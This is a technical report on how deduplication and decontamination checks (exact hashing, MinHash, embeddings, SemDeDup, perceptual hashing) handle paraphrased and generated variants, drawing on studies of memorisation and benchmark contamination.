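# Whether generated paraphrases and image variants defeat duplicate-based safeguards for training data and evaluations

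## What a duplicate check does and what a generator changes

A duplicate check compares an item, such as a web page, an exam question or a photograph, with a collection of other items to determine whether it is a copy of any of them. Developers of language models run these checks over billions of documents before training, and online platforms run them on the pictures that users upload. The methods were developed when most copies stayed close to the original, because careful rewording took a person's time. In this report, a variant is any altered copy, whether a person, ordinary software or a generative model made it. Language and image models can produce any number of variants with much less human time, and many of these keep the content of the original while sharing little of its wording or pixels.

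### Three jobs for one kind of check

Deduplication removes repeated items from a training corpus, the body of text from which a language model learns. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a typical example of two finance articles whose opening paragraphs match word for word except for the company and its stock symbol. A model that trains on both spends computation twice on much the same text and becomes more likely to memorise it. The K2 Team, the developers of an open language model, removed about 17% of the documents from the corpus for *K2-V2* (2025) by searching for exact duplicates, which are copies identical to the original apart from formatting. The true share of exact duplicates was somewhat higher because the search missed some copies with minor formatting differences.

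Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a score means little if the model has already seen the questions. Contamination occurs when test items, or equivalents of them, reach a model in training or during the test. Decontamination means searching the training data for test items and removing any matches. The pipeline behind *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a set of small models for phones and similar devices, removed 2.3 million documents this way, or 0.4% of the text by volume.

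The same idea protects people from images already in circulation. Someone who fears that a former partner will post an intimate photograph can use StopNCII, which computes a digital fingerprint of the picture on the person's own device, so the picture never leaves it. The service adds the fingerprint to a hash list, a database of fingerprints of known images, and platforms compare new uploads with that list. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, told platforms to adopt such matching by 30 September 2026 or prove that they curb these images by equally effective means.

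### The ladder of matching

Duplicate-checking methods that tolerate larger changes to an item generally take more computation and give less certain results. A made-up exam question helps show how the methods differ: "A farmer has 12 sheep and sells a third of them. How many remain?"

The most basic duplicate check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file so that even the smallest change to the file produces an entirely different code. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) accordingly define a cryptographic match as one in which the two hash values are identical. Data pipelines can disregard some differences of form by normalising text before hashing it, as *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, does. Any other change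 still produces a new hash, so replacing sheep with goats in the farmer's question is enough to avoid a match.

The next step measures n-gram overlap, the share of short word or character sequences that two texts have in common. It finds near-duplicates, which are copies that keep most of the original's words or visible layout. At web scale, developers usually estimate the overlap with MinHash, which compares compact signatures instead of full texts. *FOLD* (2026), which describes a deduplication system, lists edits, reformatting, boilerplate and reordering among the changes that can leave two documents near-duplicates by this measure.

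The measure tolerates much more alteration in long texts than in short ones. A document of 1,000 words contains 988 overlapping sequences of 13 words, and replacing one word destroys at most 13 of them. The farmer's question has 14 words and so only two such sequences, and replacing "sheep" destroys both. These sequences, called 13-grams, are a common unit for decontamination. The *MobileLLM-R2* pipeline removes any document that shares a single 13-gram with a test item, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that removes a document only if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-grams. Neither rule would catch the question about goats. Thorough rewording and translation defeat overlap checks in long texts too. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which documents a training corpus in 36 languages, notes that translated test items can escape such checks and still inflate scores.

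The corresponding tool for images is the perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Perceptual hashes still match after an image is resized, converted to another file format or given new metadata, any of which may change a cryptographic hash. Larger changes to the visible picture prevent a match. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) stresses that the method compares images without identifying what they depict. It may match similar photographs of two different hamburgers, but should not match two very different photographs of the same hamburger.

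An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, built so that similar items have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is highest, at 1, when two embeddings point in the same direction. Texts that share hardly any words can still have similar embeddings, so comparing embeddings finds many semantic duplicates, which are items with the same content but little shared wording. "After selling one in three of a dozen sheep, how many does the farmer still own?" would probably have an embedding close to that of the original question. A version about a shop with 12 lamps, a third of them broken, needs the same arithmetic, but its embedding may be farther away because the topic is different.

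Embeddings can also produce false matches, because two texts on the same subject can score as similar without being duplicates. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for equivalents of test questions. Only 60–85% of the candidate pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The same cut-off also corresponds to very different degrees of likeness in different embedding models, an observation on which *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for filtering web text, is partly based.

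In the top step, a language model judges each pair. For test questions, a semantic duplicate is an item from which a model can learn to solve the original, and neither word counts nor embeddings measure that directly. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge model with their own labels on 190 items. It identified at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs they considered unrelated. It was less accurate when a training example covered only part of a test problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs on one programming benchmark and 16.5% on another. Judging every possible pair would also take too much computation, so the team first used embeddings to select candidates. This method misses any duplicate that the embedding search ranks too low.

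Developers combine these steps. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a decontamination procedure that uses exact matching, 8-gram overlap, embeddings and a language model's judgment. *MobileLLM-R2* uses embeddings to find repeats within its corpus but a 13-gram rule to find test questions, so its checks are more likely to catch a reworded page than a reworded test question.

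### Thresholds, errors and rare targets

Every step above the cryptographic hash produces a measure of similarity, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the check counts two items as a match. A false match pairs unrelated items, and a missed match is a real copy that the check fails to recognise.

Suppose a check gives three copies the scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three unrelated items the scores 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.85 catches two of the copies and no unrelated items. Lowering it to 0.65 catches all three copies but also flags the unrelated item at 0.80. No threshold separates the two groups, because that item scores higher than the copy at 0.70.

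AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%. The example has nine pairs of one copy and one unrelated item, and the copy scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

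When copies are rare, even a check with a low false-match rate can flag far more false matches than real copies. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that semantic duplicates of test items occur naturally at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. At that rate, a million documents would contain 400 copies. A check that catches 90% of copies and has a false-match rate of 1% would find 360 of them, but it would also flag 9,996 of the other 999,600 documents, or nearly 28 false matches for every copy it finds. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false matches, but this usually requires raising the threshold, which causes the check to miss more copies.

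A test can have a respectable AUROC and still be of little use for making decisions. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, telling from a trained model whether its training data included a given document. They had an unusually good comparison, a twin model whose training data differed only where they had inserted documents. Their main measure reached an AUROC of 0.767, but at a false-match rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of the documents that had been in the training data. At that rate, if 0.2% of the documents examined had been in the training data, more than 99 in 100 flags would be wrong.

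The harm from a false match depends on the job. In deduplication, it removes one document out of billions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* accepts some false positives for the sake of speed and coverage. On a platform, it may take down a lawful picture and restrict someone's account. In its draft code, Ofcom therefore asks platforms to weigh the prevalence of abusive images and the share of false positives when they configure perceptual matching. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) adds that a setting that favours catching more images will probably need more human review. A large number of variants gives platforms a reason to loosen the matching threshold, which would probably add to moderators' work.

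### What a generator changes

Reworded copies existed before generators, but generators have made them cheaper to produce. The best public figures come from developers who rephrase web text for ordinary training purposes. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages (a token is a word or piece of a word). This took about 14,700 hours of processor time, so a single chip produced some 33 million tokens an hour, or roughly 25 million English words. On a larger scale, the data company DatologyAI made about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text by rephrasing for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a later family of models from the K2 Team, include about 10 trillion synthetic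 tokens of all kinds.

Rephrasing at this scale also makes the results of overlap checks harder to interpret. Niklaus and colleagues used n-gram overlap to search for test questions and found slightly fewer contaminated documents in the rephrased text than in the original web pages, 735 against 841 per billion tokens. They take this as evidence that leaked test items do not explain their gains. They may be right, but rewording lowers n-gram overlap even when the content of a test question survives, so the audit cannot show whether the rephrased text contains fewer test questions or only reworded ones.

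Generators do not preserve meaning perfectly, and they can repeat the same wording across outputs. When Niklaus and colleagues used models to turn web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, only 68% of the small generator's sampled outputs contained a complete solution. Another model began 115 of 1,000 outputs with the same introductory text. Some variants are therefore useless copies, and some resemble each other more than they resemble their originals.

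### Three situations

Who makes the variants, and who runs the check, affects what a defender can hope for.

Accidental variants arise when crawlers collect the same page on different dates, people translate articles, or programmers write the same function independently. Spiesberger and colleagues found a test question that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and different code in the training data that does exactly that. Because nobody adapts these variants to the check, a defender can sample them, measure how many the check misses, and expect the figure to hold until the mix of data changes.

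The outsider case differs in that someone submits variants to a defender and wants them to pass. The clearest example is a person who re-uploads a known abusive image. *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes generative systems that can rapidly create variants designed to evade existing databases. An outsider who knows which check is in use and alters the copies to get past it is an adaptive adversary. A miss rate measured on ordinary copies is a poor guide to how often such a person will succeed, because they will keep the variants that pass and discard the rest.

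In the developer case, the company that reports a benchmark score controls the training data and usually chooses the matching method, the threshold and the list of tests to search for. It also gains from a high score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the original questions can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data in the training pipeline, but does not measure how often this happens. Spiesberger and colleagues credit the laboratories with good-faith efforts to remove literal copies. Still, a developer can truthfully report that an n-gram check found no matches when the corpus contains many reworded questions, and outsiders can test the report only if the data are open. Because Olmo 3's data are open, Spiesberger and colleagues could discover that one of its training sets contained at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark word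 for word. The Olmo developers have since corrected the error.

### The question for each job

In all three situations, a variant defeats a safeguard only if the check misses it and it keeps what made the original matter. For example, a paraphrase so loose that it teaches nothing about the test question does no harm if the check misses it.

Why a duplicate matters depends on how the data is used. In a training corpus, it matters because it teaches the model the same thing again, and whether a variant does so depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how a document and its translation would each change a model during training. In weaker models, the changes followed surface features such as the language of the text, but in more capable models the two changes became increasingly similar, so a translation acted more like an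 exact repeat. A corpus may therefore be effectively free of duplicates for a small model but not for a large one.

For a benchmark, it matters whether the training data gives away the solution. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard decontamination methods on pairs in which the training item was enough to learn the test item, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. For an intimate image, the harm to the person shown matters, and it can survive cropping, recolouring or complete regeneration of the scene. A perceptual hash describes the picture as a whole, so it cannot be used to identify the same person in a new picture.

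## Removing near-copies from a text corpus

Web crawls contain a lot of repeated text. Sites mirror one another, newspapers run the same agency story, and software generates thousands of pages from one template by changing the place name. Developers of open training corpora remove much of this repetition with a procedure that dates from the 1990s, before language models could reword a page.

### From documents to signatures

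The first steps are to normalise the text and remove exact duplicates. The *K2-V2* pipeline finds exact duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record that always flags an item it has already stored but occasionally flags a new one as a repeat. The K2 Team set the rate of these false matches at 0.001, so the filter could wrongly remove about one unique document in a thousand.

To find near-duplicates, software cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping n-grams of a fixed length. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles that occur in either:

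J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "The museum will close its east wing in March so that workers can repair the roof" has 16 words, which form 12 shingles of five words each. Changing "March" to "April" replaces five of them, so the two versions share 7 shingles out of 17, a Jaccard similarity of 0.41. The same one-word change in a 500-word document leaves 491 shingles out of 501 in common, a similarity of 0.98.

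Computing the Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents is impractical, since even three million documents form about 4.5 trillion pairs. MinHash reduces the computation needed for each comparison. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Across the two documents combined, every shingle has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. The two documents' minimums match only if the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both, so they match with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers, whatever its length. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, about 90 of the 112 numbers should match.

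Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and treats two documents as candidates only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If the Jaccard similarity is *s*, a single number agrees with probability *s* and a whole band with probability *s*^*r*. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and all the bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that the procedure detects the pair is

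1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match in a given band with probability 0.8^8, or 0.168. The chance that they match in at least one of the 14 bands, and so are detected, is 1 − 0.832^14, or about 92%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a setting of 450 bands of 20, which needs 9,000 hash functions, compared with FineWeb's 112.

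| Jaccard similarity | Detected with 14 bands of 8 | Detected with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.004% | practically 0 |

The two settings perform almost identically at 0.75, but the larger signature distinguishes more sharply between cases above and below that value. The smaller one is still good enough for most purposes. *FOLD* reports a test on three million web documents in which a standard pipeline with 112 hash functions took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing every pair of signatures took five days.

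### Where a paraphrase falls on the curve

The museum's notice could also read: "Roof repairs will force the museum to shut its east wing in March." Only one of this version's nine five-word shingles, "its east wing in March", also occurs in the original. The two versions have 20 distinct shingles between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.05. At that similarity, 14 bands of 8 would detect fewer than one such pair in a billion. Even with single-word shingles, the two sentences would share only 9 of 19, and the chance of detection would be about 3%.

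Longer passages give much the same result. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, had three language models paraphrase passages of 100 tokens. On average, the paraphrases kept 8 to 29 of the 97 four-token sequences in a passage, depending on the model. If a paraphrase is as long as its original, those averages correspond to Jaccard similarities of about 0.04 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, the FineWeb setting would detect only about one pair in 65,000. Ordinary paraphrases are so far below the threshold that lowering it slightly would not catch them.

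### What the settings cost

Longer shingles make the check stricter because changing one word alters more of them. Using shingles of characters instead of words makes it less strict. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, uses five-character shingles, so "repair" and "repairs" still share most of their shingles. But unrelated texts also share many short character sequences, such as common words and endings.

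Developers also have to decide whether to verify the candidates. Penedo and colleagues treated any pair that matched in one band as duplicates, so two pages with a similarity of only 0.5 had a 5% chance of counting as copies. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* also requires an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. This check reduces false matches but cannot recover copies that never became candidates. Both pipelines then group matches into clusters and keep one document from each. If A matches C and C matches B, then A and B are in the same cluster even when they do not match each other, and one may be removed for that reason alone.

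Removing a correctly matched near-copy can also lose information. The near-duplicate search in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found, for example, a pair of flight advertisements that differ only in airports, months and the number of weekly flights, and a pair of Wikipedia pages about two categories of the same award. Deleting one of the advertisements loses little, but deleting one of the award pages could remove that category's winners from the corpus.

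Lee and colleagues also tried a finer method, which deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs verbatim elsewhere. In C4, a widely used web corpus, this removed 7.2% of the tokens, while the search for whole near-duplicate documents removed 3.0% of the documents. Deleting passages catches text repeated across otherwise different pages, but it can leave gaps in documents. Lee and colleagues warn that it may also remove a repeated attribution, leaving the content without its source.

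The scope of the search for duplicates mattered a great deal for FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues compared versions of the corpus by training otherwise identical 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. Deduplicating all 96 snapshots of the web against one another left 4 trillion of roughly 36 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. A model trained on the remaining text was hardly better than one trained without deduplication.

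To find out why, the team trained one model on the text this process had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text it had removed. The removed text produced the better model, and the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. Pages that reappear in many crawls are probably often ones that people thought were worth keeping online.

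Some developers now use duplicate counts to decide how often a document should appear in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document per cluster but gives documents from larger clusters more weight. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. The K2 Team searched for near-duplicates across 99 snapshots at once, then deliberately repeated selected material. This keeps the information in the duplicate counts, though a reworded page still counts as a new document.

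### What deduplication achieves

Early evidence strongly supports deduplication. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence that still occurred 61,036 times. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the model's output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure fell to 0.19% when the team removed near-duplicate documents and to 0.14% when they removed repeated passages. The models trained on deduplicated data were no worse at predicting ordinary text and needed less training data.

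Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted the same models with the beginnings of passages from C4 and counted a passage as memorised if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, the model trained without verbatim repeats had memorised 1.2%, and the model trained on the original data 3.6%. But deduplication did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies, partly because there are several valid definitions of a duplicate.

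Near-duplicates still predict memorisation well in newer work. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examines which examples a model will memorise when a developer trains it further. On WildChat, a highly repetitive dataset, counts of exact and near-duplicates predicted memorisation by a 1.4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96. Predictions from the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, reached 0.79.

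### Memorisation through altered copies

Shilov and colleagues measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into a collection of public-domain books, each with nine altered copies. They trained existing models on the books and tested how well the models' predictions revealed which passages had been inserted. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies.

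A variant's effect can be expressed as a fraction of an exact copy's. In one run, each passage appeared once in its original form and as nine variants, each with 10% of its tokens replaced. The passages were as easy to detect as if each had occurred 6.36 times verbatim. Excluding the original, the nine variants had the same effect as 5.36 exact copies, or about 0.60 of a copy each.

Across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, variants with 10% of their tokens replaced contributed on average 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. In one of these models, the figure was about 0.8 for variants with 5% replaced. With half the tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. A model can evidently piece a passage together from overlapping fragments, an effect called mosaic memory.

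Paraphrases contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much to verbatim memorisation as an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random contributed 0.43 times as much, even though the replacements badly damage the meaning. The paraphrases that are hardest for a shingle check to find therefore also tend to cause the least verbatim memorisation. The greater problem is text that has changed enough to escape the check but still shares long stretches of wording with the original.

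Such text is common, at least around passages that occur many times. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) sampled 2,000 passages that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile, an open training corpus of about 800 gigabytes. Almost 30% had at least one variant that differed in at most 4 of 100 tokens. For 10% of the passages, these variants outnumbered the exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the team searched for variants only among repeated passages.

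Standard deduplication leaves many of these variants in place. The developers of SlimPajama, another open corpus, removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which eliminated almost half of the data. Shilov and colleagues (2026) examined 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and estimated that each had another 3,000 variants within 10 edits per 100 tokens. Many of Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow one template but differ in names and a few facts. Deleting 50-token passages that repeat verbatim would help, but about 2,500 variants within 20 edits would remain for each passage.

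Larger models may respond more to shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and that they added the passages in a short period of extra training. Kazdan and colleagues observed that translations become more redundant as models become more capable. The two results are compatible, because a translation can repeat a lesson without helping a model recall the original wording. How much this redundancy harms large models is less certain, because Kazdan and colleagues could not train models at the scale where it appears. They used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute and found that limiting the number of unique documents hurt their larger models more than their smaller ones.

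### Beyond accidental copying

Deduplication works well against mirrored pages, reposted articles and lightly edited templates, but it is much weaker against copies designed to evade it. Shilov and colleagues (2024) studied copyright traps, unique passages that authors repeat in their work so they can later test whether a model trained on it. Deduplication can remove exact repeats, so the team tested slightly altered ones. These were much less likely to be removed, and the test for their presence still reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. The traps are defensive, but the team warns that others could use similar methods to plant misinformation.

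Deduplication also cannot guarantee privacy. Lee and colleagues point out that it does not remove passwords or medical records, which are sensitive even if they occur only once. Finding no match for a text in the training data is also weak evidence that a model cannot produce it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 conference talk, makes this point about definitions of training data that rely on n-grams.

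Much of the reworded text in a corpus is there by accident, and a shingle check cannot find that either. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content among the material that remains after aggressive deduplication. Loosening the settings would not solve the problem, because the procedure would also match unrelated documents. With 14 bands of one number each, it would detect the museum paraphrase about half the time, but it would be just as likely to match any two documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, including unrelated articles that share a subscription notice. Finding reworded text without removing so much else requires comparing meaning, which methods such as SemDeDup attempt with embeddings.

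## Removing items that mean the same

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) developed *SemDeDup*, a procedure that removes items with similar content even when they share few words or pixels. They built it mainly for LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images, and also tried it on the C4 text corpus. Several later pipelines follow the same steps with small changes.

### From embeddings to deletions

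First, an existing model converts every item into an embedding. Abbas and colleagues used a small language model for text and, for images, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, each around a central point. Within each cluster, the software computes the cosine similarity of every pair, treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keeps one item from each group of duplicates. By default, the team kept the item least similar to the cluster's centre, but keeping a random one worked as well.

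Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. If *n* items fall into *k* clusters of equal size, the software compares each item with about *n*/*k* others instead of all *n*, so the total falls from *n*² to *n*²/*k*. For LAION-440M, the team estimated that using 50,000 clusters reduced the work from 190 quadrillion comparisons to under 5 trillion. The whole procedure took about 110 hours of processor time, around 1% of the time needed to train a model on the full set.

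However, two nearly identical items can fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary, and the software then never compares them. More and smaller clusters make this more likely. Abbas and colleagues tried 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 clusters, each time training a model on the 40% of images that remained. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, stayed between 66.6% and 67.1%. The number of clusters evidently matters little for training a good model, but accuracy does not measure how many duplicates the procedure missed.

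Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SieveIVF*, measured how many clusters must be searched to find an image's matches. They took four sets of 10 million images from the training pipeline for Hunyuan, a family of models from the Chinese company Tencent, and divided each set into about 2,400 clusters. For a sample of images, they located up to ten of the closest matches above the threshold. In three sets, the nearest cluster typically held all of an image's matches. In the fourth, which consists of images of tables, finding them all typically meant searching five clusters, and for one image in ten it meant at least 16. A procedure that searches only one cluster would therefore miss some matches for at least half of the table images that have them.

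Searching more clusters finds more duplicates but takes longer. Pipelines often search a fixed number of clusters for every item, although many items have no match anywhere. In the Tencent data, the share of items without a match ranged from 30% for the tables to 91% for photographs of scenes containing text. Hu and colleagues' program works outward from the nearest cluster and stops after eight in a row yield no match. It ran 4.1 to 7.6 times faster than a fixed search, and the share of matches it found was at most 1.13 percentage points lower.

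The original method made training more efficient. Even at a similarity threshold above 0.999, 30% of the images in LAION-440M had a duplicate, and one cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. With a threshold of 0.93, Abbas and colleagues removed 37% of the images without any loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Lowering the threshold to about 0.88 removed half the images and halved the training time, while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

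The gains for text were smaller, partly because C4's creators had already removed many repeats. Models that made several passes over a heavily pruned C4 needed 10–15% less computation to match a model trained once on the full data. On a less curated corpus, the embedding step can still find many repeats after an overlap check. The *CuraWeb* pipeline removed about 1.5 billion documents this way, 19.4% of those left after MinHash, and models trained on data that skipped this step performed worse. Many of the removed pages came from templates, such as tax calculators for different places, or were later crawls of a page that had changed slightly.

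### Choices in current pipelines

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data, lists essentially the same steps. NVIDIA also applied the method to video for Cosmos, a family of models that predict how physical scenes develop. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that the pipeline used 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of the training data. It kept the highest-resolution copy from each group of duplicates so that deduplication would not lower the quality of the footage.

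In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 44.8 million prompts to build a training set for image generators. Many of the prompts followed similar patterns. The researchers decided against MinHash because two prompts can share most of their wording and still describe different pictures. Instead, they treated any two prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. They compared prompts within each of 128 groups and then across groups, which can catch duplicates that the grouping had separated. This left 5.6 million prompts, or about one in eight. The language model's prompts were evidently very repetitive, although a threshold as low as 0.8 probably also removed some prompts for distinct pictures.

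Some developers omit the embedding step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that uses MinHash to find candidate duplicates and then checks most of them by edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn one text into the other. This check is good at rejecting false matches but is not designed to find paraphrases. Removing more items does not always help. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, reports that D4, a more aggressive successor to SemDeDup, brought no further improvement. D4 adds two stages to SemDeDup's procedure, one of which discards items close to the cluster centres.

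### Same topic or same content

The museum notice from the previous section shows why a threshold is hard to choose. The original and its paraphrase both announce that the east wing will close in March for roof repairs. "The museum will close its west wing in May so that workers can repair the lift" is a separate announcement that visitors also need. An embedding summarises a whole text in a few hundred numbers, so a different month or place may barely change it. The separate announcement could easily score as high as the paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to remove the paraphrase would then remove the separate announcement too.

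*CuraWeb* measured how often this error occurs by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge pairs of web documents at different levels of similarity. The middle column below gives the share of pairs that were not really duplicates, and the right-hand column gives the share after *CuraWeb* added a voting rule.

| Cosine similarity | False matches, single pairs | False matches, with voting |
|---|---|---|
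| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Even in the highest similarity band, more than a third of the pairs were false matches. Technical documents are especially likely to be falsely matched because pages about the same subject use the same specialised terms. The team obtained these figures with the best of four embedding models. Another, jina-v3, gave too much weight to the beginnings of documents, and more than 40% of its high-similarity matches were false.

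These rates do not carry over to other kinds of data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of test questions and found many real ones at much lower similarities, and a pair's chance of being a duplicate rose almost steadily with its score. Cosine similarity is therefore informative, but a developer has to calibrate it for each dataset and embedding model. For example, Hu and colleagues report thresholds from 0.85 to 0.93 for four sets of images that all use the same kind of embedding.

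Under the voting rule, each match gives a document points, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one above 0.99. The pipeline deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10. This reduces false matches because each deletion requires several similar documents. However, one match is never enough, so the pipeline always keeps a document that has only one paraphrase in the corpus. The rule suits templates with thousands of copies, which is also where Penedo and colleagues suspected that deduplication helps most.

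Sometimes the threshold depends more on how much data researchers want to keep than on what counts as a duplicate. Abbas and colleagues chose a target size, then adjusted the threshold on a tenth of the clusters until it kept roughly that amount. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it means that the "semantic duplicates" a paper reports removing may be anything from altered copies of one photograph to photographs of different dogs in different parks. In C4, strict thresholds mostly removed templated text, while looser ones also removed different advertisements for Nike shoes.

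A single project may need more than one similarity threshold. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for verifying factual claims, reports that MinHash missed paraphrased claims. The developers added an embedding check that removed training claims with a similarity of at least 0.70 to another training claim or at least 0.90 to a test claim. The lower threshold removes more claims, which does little harm if the aim is variety. The higher threshold preserves more training data, but it also keeps a paraphrase of a test claim that scores 0.85.

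### What deletion loses

*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when a pipeline deletes correctly matched items. In the collections it studied, several records may show the same image with different captions. One caption might mention the dog in a picture and another the beach behind it. SemDeDup compares only the images, so it would keep one record and delete the other along with its caption.

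Liu and colleagues examined 50 groups of matching records. Keeping only one record per group would have meant 187 deletions. Between 70 and 141 of these would have lost a fact that no remaining caption in the group contained, depending on how strictly two AI auditors counted. Their own method, which uses a vision-language model to check whether each caption adds anything, made only 28 deletions, of which 5 to 15 lost a fact. Deleting 28 records at random would have lost a fact about 11 to 21 times, so the method does help.

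Grouping can also magnify a small number of errors. In one test, a classifier made no false matches among the labelled pairs, but the groups built from its matches joined 7.7 million pairs of records that showed different things. One picture of people playing frisbee had a mistaken caption about a giraffe and a zebra, which linked the frisbee pictures to the giraffe pictures, and further links extended the group to 33,362 records. Limiting group size reduced the wrongly joined pairs to 385. A low error rate on sampled pairs is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline deletes the right items.

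### When a paraphrase acts like a repeat

Deleting a paraphrase matters less if a model would have learned almost nothing new from it. Kazdan and colleagues tested this by comparing documents' gradients. A document's gradient describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change for the model to predict that document better. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction, training on either one has much the same immediate effect.

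The team made separate altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages by translating them into Chinese, French and German, replacing some of the characters, dropping about 5% of the words, or capitalising every other letter. They compared the gradient of each altered page with that of its original, using pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline. In capable models, the other alterations showed the alignment already described for translations. In weaker models, some altered pages were no closer to their originals than two unrelated pages were to each other. The alignment also grew during training, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach a given level. None of the alterations was a paraphrase by a language model, so extending the result to ordinary rewording is an inference, but a plausible one because translation changes almost every word.

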